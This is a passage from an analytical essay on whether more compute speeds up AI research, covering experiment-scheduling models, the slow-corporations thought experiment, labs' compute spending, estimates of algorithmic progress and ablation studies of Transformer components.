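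| Use of the extra chips | Time for all six decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks |
| Test two variants of each change | 12 weeks, with better choices |
| Shorten each run, with a perfect speed-up | 6 weeks |
| Shorten each run, starting from the critical batch size | 9 weeks |
| Guess ahead, right half the time | 8.4 weeks on average |
| Guess ahead, right 80% of the time | 7.0 weeks on average |

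Testing two variants per decision and keeping the better one saves time indirectly, by making each improvement larger. If changes improve efficiency by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the better of two improves it by about 12.8% on average. After six decisions, the lab's methods are 2.06 times as efficient, compared with 1.77 times if it tests one variant per decision. They pass 1.77 after the fifth decision, in week 10 instead of week 12. The added benefit of each extra variant shrinks quickly. With ten variants per decision, the lab would pass that level in week 8.

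The 9-week figure for faster runs comes from McCandlish and colleagues' formula. Under that formula, doubling a batch that is already at the critical size cuts the number of training steps from 2 times the minimum to 1.5 times, so a two-week run still takes ten and a half days.

The lab can guess ahead by starting the second run at the same time as the first, based on how it expects the first to turn out. If the guess is right, the lab has made two decisions in two weeks; otherwise, it has to discard and repeat the second run. Good research taste saves calendar time because a team that can predict its results has to repeat fewer runs.

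The lab could avoid guessing by testing every branch, but it would need more than twice the chips. Testing two decisions at once takes three runs, one for the first change and two for the second, with and without the first. Three decisions take seven runs, and all six take 63. The lab would therefore finish the project in 6 weeks with three times the chips, 4 weeks with seven times and 2 weeks with 63 times.

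All this assumes that every result affects the next test. If the six changes did not interact, the lab could test them side by side with six times the chips and finish in two weeks, though it might need another run to check the combination. The time extra compute can save therefore depends heavily on how often one result changes what is worth testing next, and there is little data on that.

### The slow-corporations thought experiment

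Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies to test intuitions about the same trade-off. Each company has 10 million H100-years of compute in total. An H100-year is the compute from one H100 chip running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
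| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median of a frontier lab | a frontier lab after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland start from the premise that SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp despite having the same compute. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. They then assume that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is roughly the same kind of step, with 50 times the working time and a larger, better staff.

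The argument also needs a reason to think that returns to labour don't run out just above today's level. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. NormalCorp would look to them the way AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they could just as easily suppose that faster researchers would hardly help. If all of this holds, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is about twenty times. Conversely, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automating research.

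According to one commenter, the first premise is appealing for the wrong reason. SlowCorp's most obvious problem is that adding chips cannot make a large training run finish in a week, because moving data takes too long. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this problem, since they want to compare time to think, not time to run experiments. The commenter, told to imagine chips 50 times as fast, still had trouble ignoring it and answered that SlowCorp would then also need faster networks, data collection and deliveries. Finding SlowCorp hopeless because its runs would not finish is evidence that serial time matters, but it is weak evidence about whether more or faster researchers would help.

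Another commenter calculated that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and asked what anyone would do with them. Today's research practices suit today's ratio of people to chips. If the field had developed with SlowCorp's ratio, its frontier runs might finish in a day and software would handle most of the tuning. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much, so the first premise may exaggerate the gap. I think this is the most damaging objection, because AutomatedCorp would have plenty of working time to adapt to its own unusual ratio, while SlowCorp has none.

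Others doubted that AutomatedCorp could use its staff effectively. One compared research to pregnancy, which nine women cannot complete in one month, and feared that a thousand teams would find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that even with a harsh penalty for parallel work (λ = 0.4 in the notation of the economic models), 50 times as many workers would make research about five times as fast, and that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and better.

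A further objection, arising from the near-frontier model, was that AutomatedCorp would run out of large experiments however well its researchers think. It could aim for a smaller final model, of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and run many experiments near that size. Greenblatt and Lifland's side of the exchange estimated that this would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The critic doubted that this approach always works, because any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might never have led to tool use or reasoning models.

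One commenter proposed settling such disputes with toy models that treat research as a tree of dependent results, which could be deep and narrow or wide with many ways round a slow step. The person who replied doubted that this would add much to existing evidence on parallel work. The six-decision project is a tree of this kind, and we can use it to make a rough estimate for the lab with ten times the chips. If the lab's runs are already at the critical batch size, its best plan is to test seven branches at once and use the remaining chips to shorten each run. The project then takes about 3.4 weeks instead of 12, which is about 3.5 times faster. With a hundred times the chips it takes 1.6 weeks. More chips can't bring it below one week, because even an unlimited batch size only halves the steps in each two-week run. To go faster, the lab would need an optimizer that takes fewer steps, or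 experiments that give a reliable answer in less than two weeks.

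## What labs' spending shows about experiments

Labs use most of their research compute for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released.

OpenAI has not published that split. Epoch AI estimated it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The reports listed the year's costs as $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over multiple years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, so it counted research compute as $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion with training compute. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7%. Without any adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%.

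The cost of the final runs is also an estimate, and GPT-4.5 probably makes up most of it. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give roughly $390 million. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. The exact share is uncertain, but final runs almost certainly made up less than half of that spending.

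Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release. They estimated each model's cost by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP a chip delivers per hour (15–35% of its peak speed in the main training stage), then multiplying by a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

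| Developer | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Everything else, as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Ai2, for Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | 4.6 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is too low because Denain and Wu could remove the cost of Hailuo's final training runs but not the cost of the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not research on hardware it owns.

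Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so these shares of spending understate final runs' share of operations. If final runs used chips twice as fully as experiments, 10% of the spending would pay for 18% of the operations, and experiments would still account for the other 82%.

The last row of the table is based on measurements. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the chip-hours used for Ai2's Olmo 3 models and found that 82.2% went to development, meaning searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures and failed runs. The count excludes another 4.9 million hours spent generating synthetic data on a different type of chip. In earlier work on models with a simpler training process, development took only about half of the total.

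Most of that increase came from adding stages. Pretraining, the first stage on general text, had the lowest development share, at 68.5%, because the final run is so large. Every later stage was above 91%, and the stage that chooses the mix of specialised data reached 97.5%. Morrison and colleagues count at least six rounds of experimentation, compared with one in a pretraining-only project. The experiment share can therefore rise because labs have more things to tune, even if no single experiment has become more useful.

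Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. These companies can copy what worked elsewhere, so they should spend relatively more on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. With only three companies and such wide error ranges, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

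### How much of the new compute reaches researchers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing fleet grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But R&D's share of the company's compute spending fell from nearly three-quarters in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, with the other half going to serving customers.

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Its total compute spending rose faster, from just under $7 billion to a reported $16 billion. If OpenAI's chips were divided in the same proportions as its spending, the number used for R&D roughly tripled, from about 280,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 870,000 a year later. The chip count grew more than R&D spending because newer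 chips do more per dollar, and because year-end counts include growth that spending over the whole year only partly reflects.

Headcount at frontier labs also rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, R&D chips per employee at OpenAI would have grown by at most half in 2025, and perhaps not at all. That is far less than the 17-fold growth in the fleet, though the figure for researchers alone could differ because headcount includes salespeople and lawyers.

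The extra R&D compute seems to have gone mainly to experiments. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D budget had nearly doubled. New reinforcement learning methods could match the performance of a much larger pretraining run, and OpenAI applied them to a smaller model. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time to run. In the near-frontier model, the useful quantity is the ratio of experiment compute to final training compute, so researchers' position improved that year. Epoch AI expected final runs to start growing again, which would reverse some of the gain.

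Anthropic's IPO filing shows a similarly fast rise in compute spending. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the 2026 spending went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. These figures imply that Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 than on all its compute in the first half of 2025. It is unknown how much of the R&D compute went to final training runs, and a growing share of R&D compute at the leading labs runs coding agents.

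Spending has kept rising since. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and if half of its compute still goes to R&D, that would account for about $25 billion of the roughly $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026. Some of this growth reflects higher prices rather than more computing, because rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

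At companies with other businesses, researchers compete for compute with those businesses as well as with chatbot users. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's total. Meta also uses its chips to select posts and advertisements. SpaceX, which owns the lab behind the Grok models, has rented Anthropic a whole data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or roughly half of what the Grok lab had in use at the end of 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the agreement, which covers capacity at two sites, is priced at $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX would presumably have kept those chips if it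 thought its own researchers could make better use of them, although it was also building more.

The labs can keep increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry for only a few more years. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five largest labs together probably used less than half. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock triples. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and both grow at that pace, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could increase their research compute faster than the world's stock grows only by using chips that would otherwise serve customers or do final training runs.

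### From a budget share to an elasticity

Labs know more than outsiders about what an extra chip does for their research, and their budgets reveal some of it. Suppose a lab wants a given amount of research effort F, made from experiment compute K and researchers L, at the lowest cost. A unit of compute costs p and a researcher costs w. As in the economic models, the lab has found the cheapest mix once an extra dollar buys as much research from chips as from staff:

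(∂F/∂K) / p = (∂F/∂L) / w

Here ∂F/∂K is the research gained from one more unit of compute, and ∂F/∂L the research gained from one more researcher. The equation means that prices are proportional to these gains, so we can replace p and w with them in compute's share of spending, S:

S = pK / (pK + wL) = (∂F/∂K)·K / [(∂F/∂K)·K + (∂F/∂L)·L] = (∂F/∂K)·K / F

The last step assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles F. The two terms in the square brackets then add up to F by Euler's theorem. This leaves the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, which is the percentage by which F rises when K rises by 1%.

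If a lab spends $600 million a year on experiment compute and $300 million on research staff, compute's share is two-thirds, so 1% more compute, which costs $6 million, should raise research effort by 0.67%. Adding 1% more staff, which costs $3 million, should raise it by 0.33%. The gain per extra million dollars is about 0.11% in both cases, and the two gains must be equal if the lab is minimising its costs.

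That split is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of model development costs. Anthropic's total R&D expense in the first half of 2026 was $9.74 billion, according to R&D World. If all compute not used to serve customers counts as R&D, at least $6 billion of that expense was compute, or a little over 60%. Excluding a tenth of the compute for final training runs lowers the share by only two or three percentage points.

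The spending shares can also serve as weights for combining the growth of different inputs. If R&D chips triple in a year and staff grow 2.5-fold, research effort grows by a factor of 3^(2/3) × 2.5^(1/3), or about 2.8, and chips account for roughly 70% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Labs' heavy spending on chips is some evidence against the view that discovery depends mainly on talent.

Extra compute raises the pace of algorithmic progress by less than it raises research effort, because some of the added work is duplicated. The formula for F leaves out this duplication, which enters through the exponent λ. If the elasticity of research effort is two-thirds and λ = 0.5, 1% more compute speeds up progress by 0.33%.

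The same reasoning gives a strange answer when applied to the split between experiments and final runs. A lab that wants to maximise the effective compute of this year's model (algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the size of the final run) should divide its compute between experiments and final runs in the ratio ε to 1, where ε is the percentage by which 1% more experiment compute raises efficiency at the end of the year. OpenAI's split in 2024 would imply that ε was about 9. But if efficiency triples each year and the pace of progress rises with the square root of compute, ε is 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55, and experiments should get only 35% of the compute.

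Part of the gap exists because better algorithms also help later models, while a final run produces only one model. Labs also have reasons to keep final runs small, since large models are expensive to serve and long runs delay a release. The "experiments" category also includes synthetic data, failed jobs and unreleased models. The 90% therefore doesn't directly measure how much experiments speed up discovery. The split between compute and staff is better evidence, because both are inputs to the same research.

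### When the share misleads

The argument assumes that labs spend sensibly, but they plainly disagree about how much compute is worth buying. In late 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some players were "YOLO-ing" and that they "pull the risk dial too far". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* interprets the remark as aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic's compute bill was then a little over 40% of OpenAI's. By May 2026 Anthropic was renting a rival's data centre, possibly at well above the market price. Both companies were betting mainly on demand from customers, so the episode shows more about how hard compute needs are to forecast than about the value of experiments.

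A lab may also be unable to buy the mix it wants. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments run for one to twenty years, and a lab can't revise contracts like these each time its research changes direction. If a lab would buy more chips at the going price but can't get them, an extra chip is worth more than it costs, and compute's elasticity is higher than its share of spending. The elasticity is lower than that share if the lab can't find enough good researchers, or if its researchers get spare chips that it bought for customers and would have to pay for anyway.

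A lab that spends too much because its rivals do can still divide the money sensibly between chips and people, which is all the derivation needs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. That is a reason to spend more on every kind of research. Rivalry distorts the split only if chips have some value apart from the research they make possible. They may have such value, since OpenAI has presented its lead in compute to investors as a selling point, and chips under contract to one lab are not available to another.

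The most serious limitation is that a share describes small changes, and the question here is about ten times as many chips. With a two-thirds share today, the CES formula gives these answers before any penalty for duplicated work:

| σ | Research effort with 1% more compute | With 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | +0.67% | 6.2× |
| 1 | +0.67% | 4.6× |
| 0.61 | +0.67% | 3.1× |

A single year's budget is not enough to tell these three labs apart. A lab at σ = 0 could also have the same budget. If each researcher needed exactly 100 chips and could not use more, the lab would buy chips and hire researchers in that fixed proportion, and chips might well take up two-thirds of the budget. The derivation fails for this lab because it has no trade-off to make between chips and researchers.

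## Measured rates of algorithmic progress as compute grew

If compute speeds up discovery, algorithms should have improved faster when labs added chips faster. To check this, we need to know how fast algorithms improved, but researchers' central estimates for language models range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Two ways to measure

The simpler method tracks the least compute that reaches a fixed capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then pick a narrow band of scores, find the first model in it, and keep each later model that reached the band with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these record-holders is the rate of progress. Here is an invented example:

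| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 2 × 10²⁵ | first in the band |
| B | January 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| C | July 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | no |
| D | January 2026 | 8 × 10²³ | yes |

Model C is not a record because B had already reached the band with less compute. From A to D, the compute needed fell 25-fold in two years, and a line through the logarithms of the three records gives a fivefold fall each year. This result depends heavily on A. If A's developer had used poor methods and made up for them with four times the compute, the fall would have been 100-fold, or tenfold a year, even with B and D unchanged.

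Short gaps between releases can cause much bigger errors. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

The other method fits a statistical model of compute, date and performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

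L = a / (N · e^(gt))^α + b / (D · e^(ht))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The constants a, b, α and β describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates g and h represent algorithmic progress. A model released a year later performs as if it had e^g times the parameters and e^h times the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

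*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simpler formula for its main estimate: score = k · ln(compute) + b. The term b represents the quality of a lab's methods and data, and k is how much extra compute raises the score. To find k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, because these share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that yearly gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

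### From 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year

The oldest estimates are for image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reimplemented popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year.

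For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the fixed-capability method to models from 2023 to 2025 and included the effects of later training stages. The median gain across capability levels was 16-fold per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold.

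Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published another statistical estimate in 2025. Epoch AI reports it as threefold, while Cunningham and colleagues report it as 3.5-fold. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed this work and guessed tenfold for all stages of training combined, but warned that his guess could easily change.

Estimates from the second half of 2026 are no closer together than earlier ones. In October, Tadepalli combined four earlier figures and got 2.5-fold a year. The main figure of the four is for the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, so the result is only partly about training. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), published in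 August, still cites a range of threefold to 60-fold.

| Estimate for language models | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Scher, 2025 | catching up with earlier models | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
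| Anson Ho, 2026 | all training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Scher's range belongs to an overall guess of 20-fold, and the range for the 2024 estimate comes from a later reanalysis with updated data.

Scher's figures are so high partly because they measure catch-up, or how quickly anyone can match an existing model with less compute. Followers can train on a leading model's outputs and copy its published methods, and they know that the goal is reachable. A frontier lab has none of these advantages. Its rate of progress depends on how well last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute, which nobody observes because no lab trains its biggest model with outdated methods.

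One critic objected that Scher's result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still distrusted a method that gave estimates of twofold a year at one capability level and 30,000-fold at another. Later models are also more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Even so, the critic's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall on this measure.

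The statistical method is less erratic but still sensitive to the analyst's choices. With the data from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the estimate is fourfold using the value of k from Llama 2 and 20-fold using the value from Llama 3.1. Estimating k from all models together gives 2.7-fold, and an ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who can see a leading lab's internal results, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A rate between threefold and tenfold seems most plausible for progress at the frontier.

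### When better labs also use more compute

The formula in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and that labs choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

Suppose two labs train models in the same year, and one has both ten times the data and better methods. The analyst can see the extra data but not the methods, so the fit attributes the whole difference in loss to data. It then overestimates how much dataset growth contributed over the years and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias reverses if labs with better methods use less data. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic's algorithms are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the leading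 model with a modest dataset and has no reason to use a bigger one.

Whitfill simulated results using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and unobserved quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. Controlled experiments gave an exponent β of around 0.37, while the fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill's first-pass reading is that the fit overstates the yearly growth rate about ninefold, so a threefold yearly improvement would actually be about 13%. The two values could differ for many other reasons, and the original paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. Anson Ho, a co-author of that paper, nevertheless calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

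If more experiments lead to better algorithms, labs with more compute will tend to have both the biggest training runs and the best algorithms. The statistical method would then attribute some of the benefit of those experiments to bigger training runs, and so understate how much research compute speeds up algorithmic progress.

### How much of the progress is better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He thinks few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive impact. The main ones are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an intermediate training stage on selected data, and both depend heavily on the datasets. He considers the effects of other changes, such as the Muon optimizer, tiny compared with those of better data.

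Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, makes this more plausible. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that differences in the models' design could explain that gain. Better data could explain more of it. DistilBERT, an early small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

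*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model improvements between GPT-2 and the open model OLMo 2 with improvements in public datasets over a similar period. GPT-2's training data came from web pages linked on Reddit, whereas newer collections draw on the whole internet and use much better filters. The article's "naive interpretation" is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering.

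Distillation alone probably does not explain the high estimates. When Ho, Denain and colleagues added known distilled models to their data, their estimate fell from sixfold to fivefold. This result is not conclusive, because labs often do not disclose distillation and many recent models use some synthetic data.

Even if Millidge is right, experiment compute could still matter a great deal, because labs need trial runs to find out which data helps. Ai2's search for the best mix of specialised data for Olmo 3 used far more compute than the final training run of that stage. But labs also buy data from outside companies such as Surge AI, which reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Data spending is therefore another possible cause of progress that grew alongside chips and staff.

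### Did progress speed up when compute did?

Estimated rates of algorithmic progress rise over time, from 1.7-fold a year for image classifiers up to 2019 to sixfold or more a year for recent language models. This rise may not mean that progress accelerated, because the tasks and methods also changed, and recent estimates include more of the later training stages.

A single capability scale avoids some of these problems. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved by 0.35 points a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete suggest a similar acceleration in 2024. This is still weak evidence of faster algorithmic progress. The 1.95-fold speed-up falls just short of the paper's threshold for detecting an acceleration, and in simulated data without any acceleration, the paper's procedure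 falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Capability also depends on the size of training runs, and the record-setting models after October 2024 were all reasoning models, so one major innovation may account for much of the change.

We should not expect progress to accelerate just because labs have more compute than before, since ideas get harder to find and labs need growing inputs to keep the same pace. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes steady growth of about fourfold a year over the past decade, driven by cheaper computing and rising investment. With such steady growth in inputs, we would expect a constant rate of algorithmic progress if compute mattered. To test this, we would need a period when compute growth clearly changed.

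Computing capacity, staff and algorithmic efficiency have also grown at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year and staff at frontier labs two- to threefold a year. They use a threefold annual rate for algorithmic efficiency.

The table shows two results for each of three weights on compute, assuming that staff grow 2.5-fold a year and research effort follows the Cobb-Douglas form. The first is the return to research (doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort) that would produce threefold progress. The second is how much ten times as many chips would speed up research at first if no work were duplicated.

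| Weight on compute | Yearly growth of research effort | Return needed for 3× progress | Initial speed with 10× chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5× | 1.20 | 1× |
| 2/3 | 3.0× | 1.00 | 4.6× |
| 1 | 3.3× | 0.92 | 10× |

All three rows fit the historical growth rates equally well, and all three returns lie within the range of estimates that Tadepalli collects. But ten times the chips would not speed up research at all in the first row and would speed it up tenfold in the last. Compute, staff and efficiency have all grown at nearly constant percentage rates, so a regression cannot reliably separate the effects of compute, staff and anything else that grows steadily, such as spending on data.

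Even a big change in compute growth would be hard to detect in measured rates of algorithmic progress. In the middle row, if the stock of chips started growing tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold, algorithmic progress would eventually rise from threefold to 6.3-fold a year. Both rates fall within Anson Ho's 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

### Better models without bigger training runs

Training compute departed from its usual trend in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, did not grow much, but models still became more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.65 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale at its high reasoning setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, released that February. That gain equals about a year of progress at the usual pace, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

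With the average k of 0.168, achieving the same improvement with GPT-4.5's recipe would have taken about 28 times its training compute, compared with 16 times using Llama 2's k and more than 100 times using Llama 3.1's. Much of the gain came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. GPT-5 also needed more compute to answer each question at that setting, so the comparison overstates the total savings.

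Scale-dependent innovations, whose gains grow with the size of training runs, do not explain the progress in 2025 well, and Anson Ho thinks better data is a more likely cause. But experiments continued during the pause in training runs, and OpenAI probably had about three times as many R&D chips at the end of the year as at the start. The improvement could therefore have come from the extra experiments, better data, or the researchers who developed reasoning models.

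Data on training compute since 2024 is also scarce, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who ask labs to publish it. Even complete records would not solve the problem Whitfill raises, which is that labs choose their compute in light of how good their algorithms are. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changed labs' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms.

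## Ablation and scaling experiments: do gains depend on compute?

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose both the algorithm and the amount of compute, so neither depends on how good a lab already is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the gain they could reconstruct to two changes that improve efficiency more in larger training runs.

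The larger of the two was the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models use it. Each token in a Transformer can draw directly on all earlier tokens, so chips can process a whole passage at once during training.

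### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes one component of a system, or swaps it for an older version, to see how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped components one at a time, retuned the learning rate and recorded how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. If the model needs 1.44 times as much compute with the older component, the newer one has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44.

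| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of four components: rescaling, encoding of word order, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but the measured figure was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. The step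 from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer contributes about sixfold in both calculations, so both shortfalls come from the same four changes.

Their explanation is that the parts of a modern recipe suit one another. They compare a single old component to a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. The loss measured in an ablation would then include the effect of the mismatch as well as the engine's age. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) combined three changes in a 50-million-parameter model and measured a gain of 3.48, against 3.65 from multiplying the separate gains.

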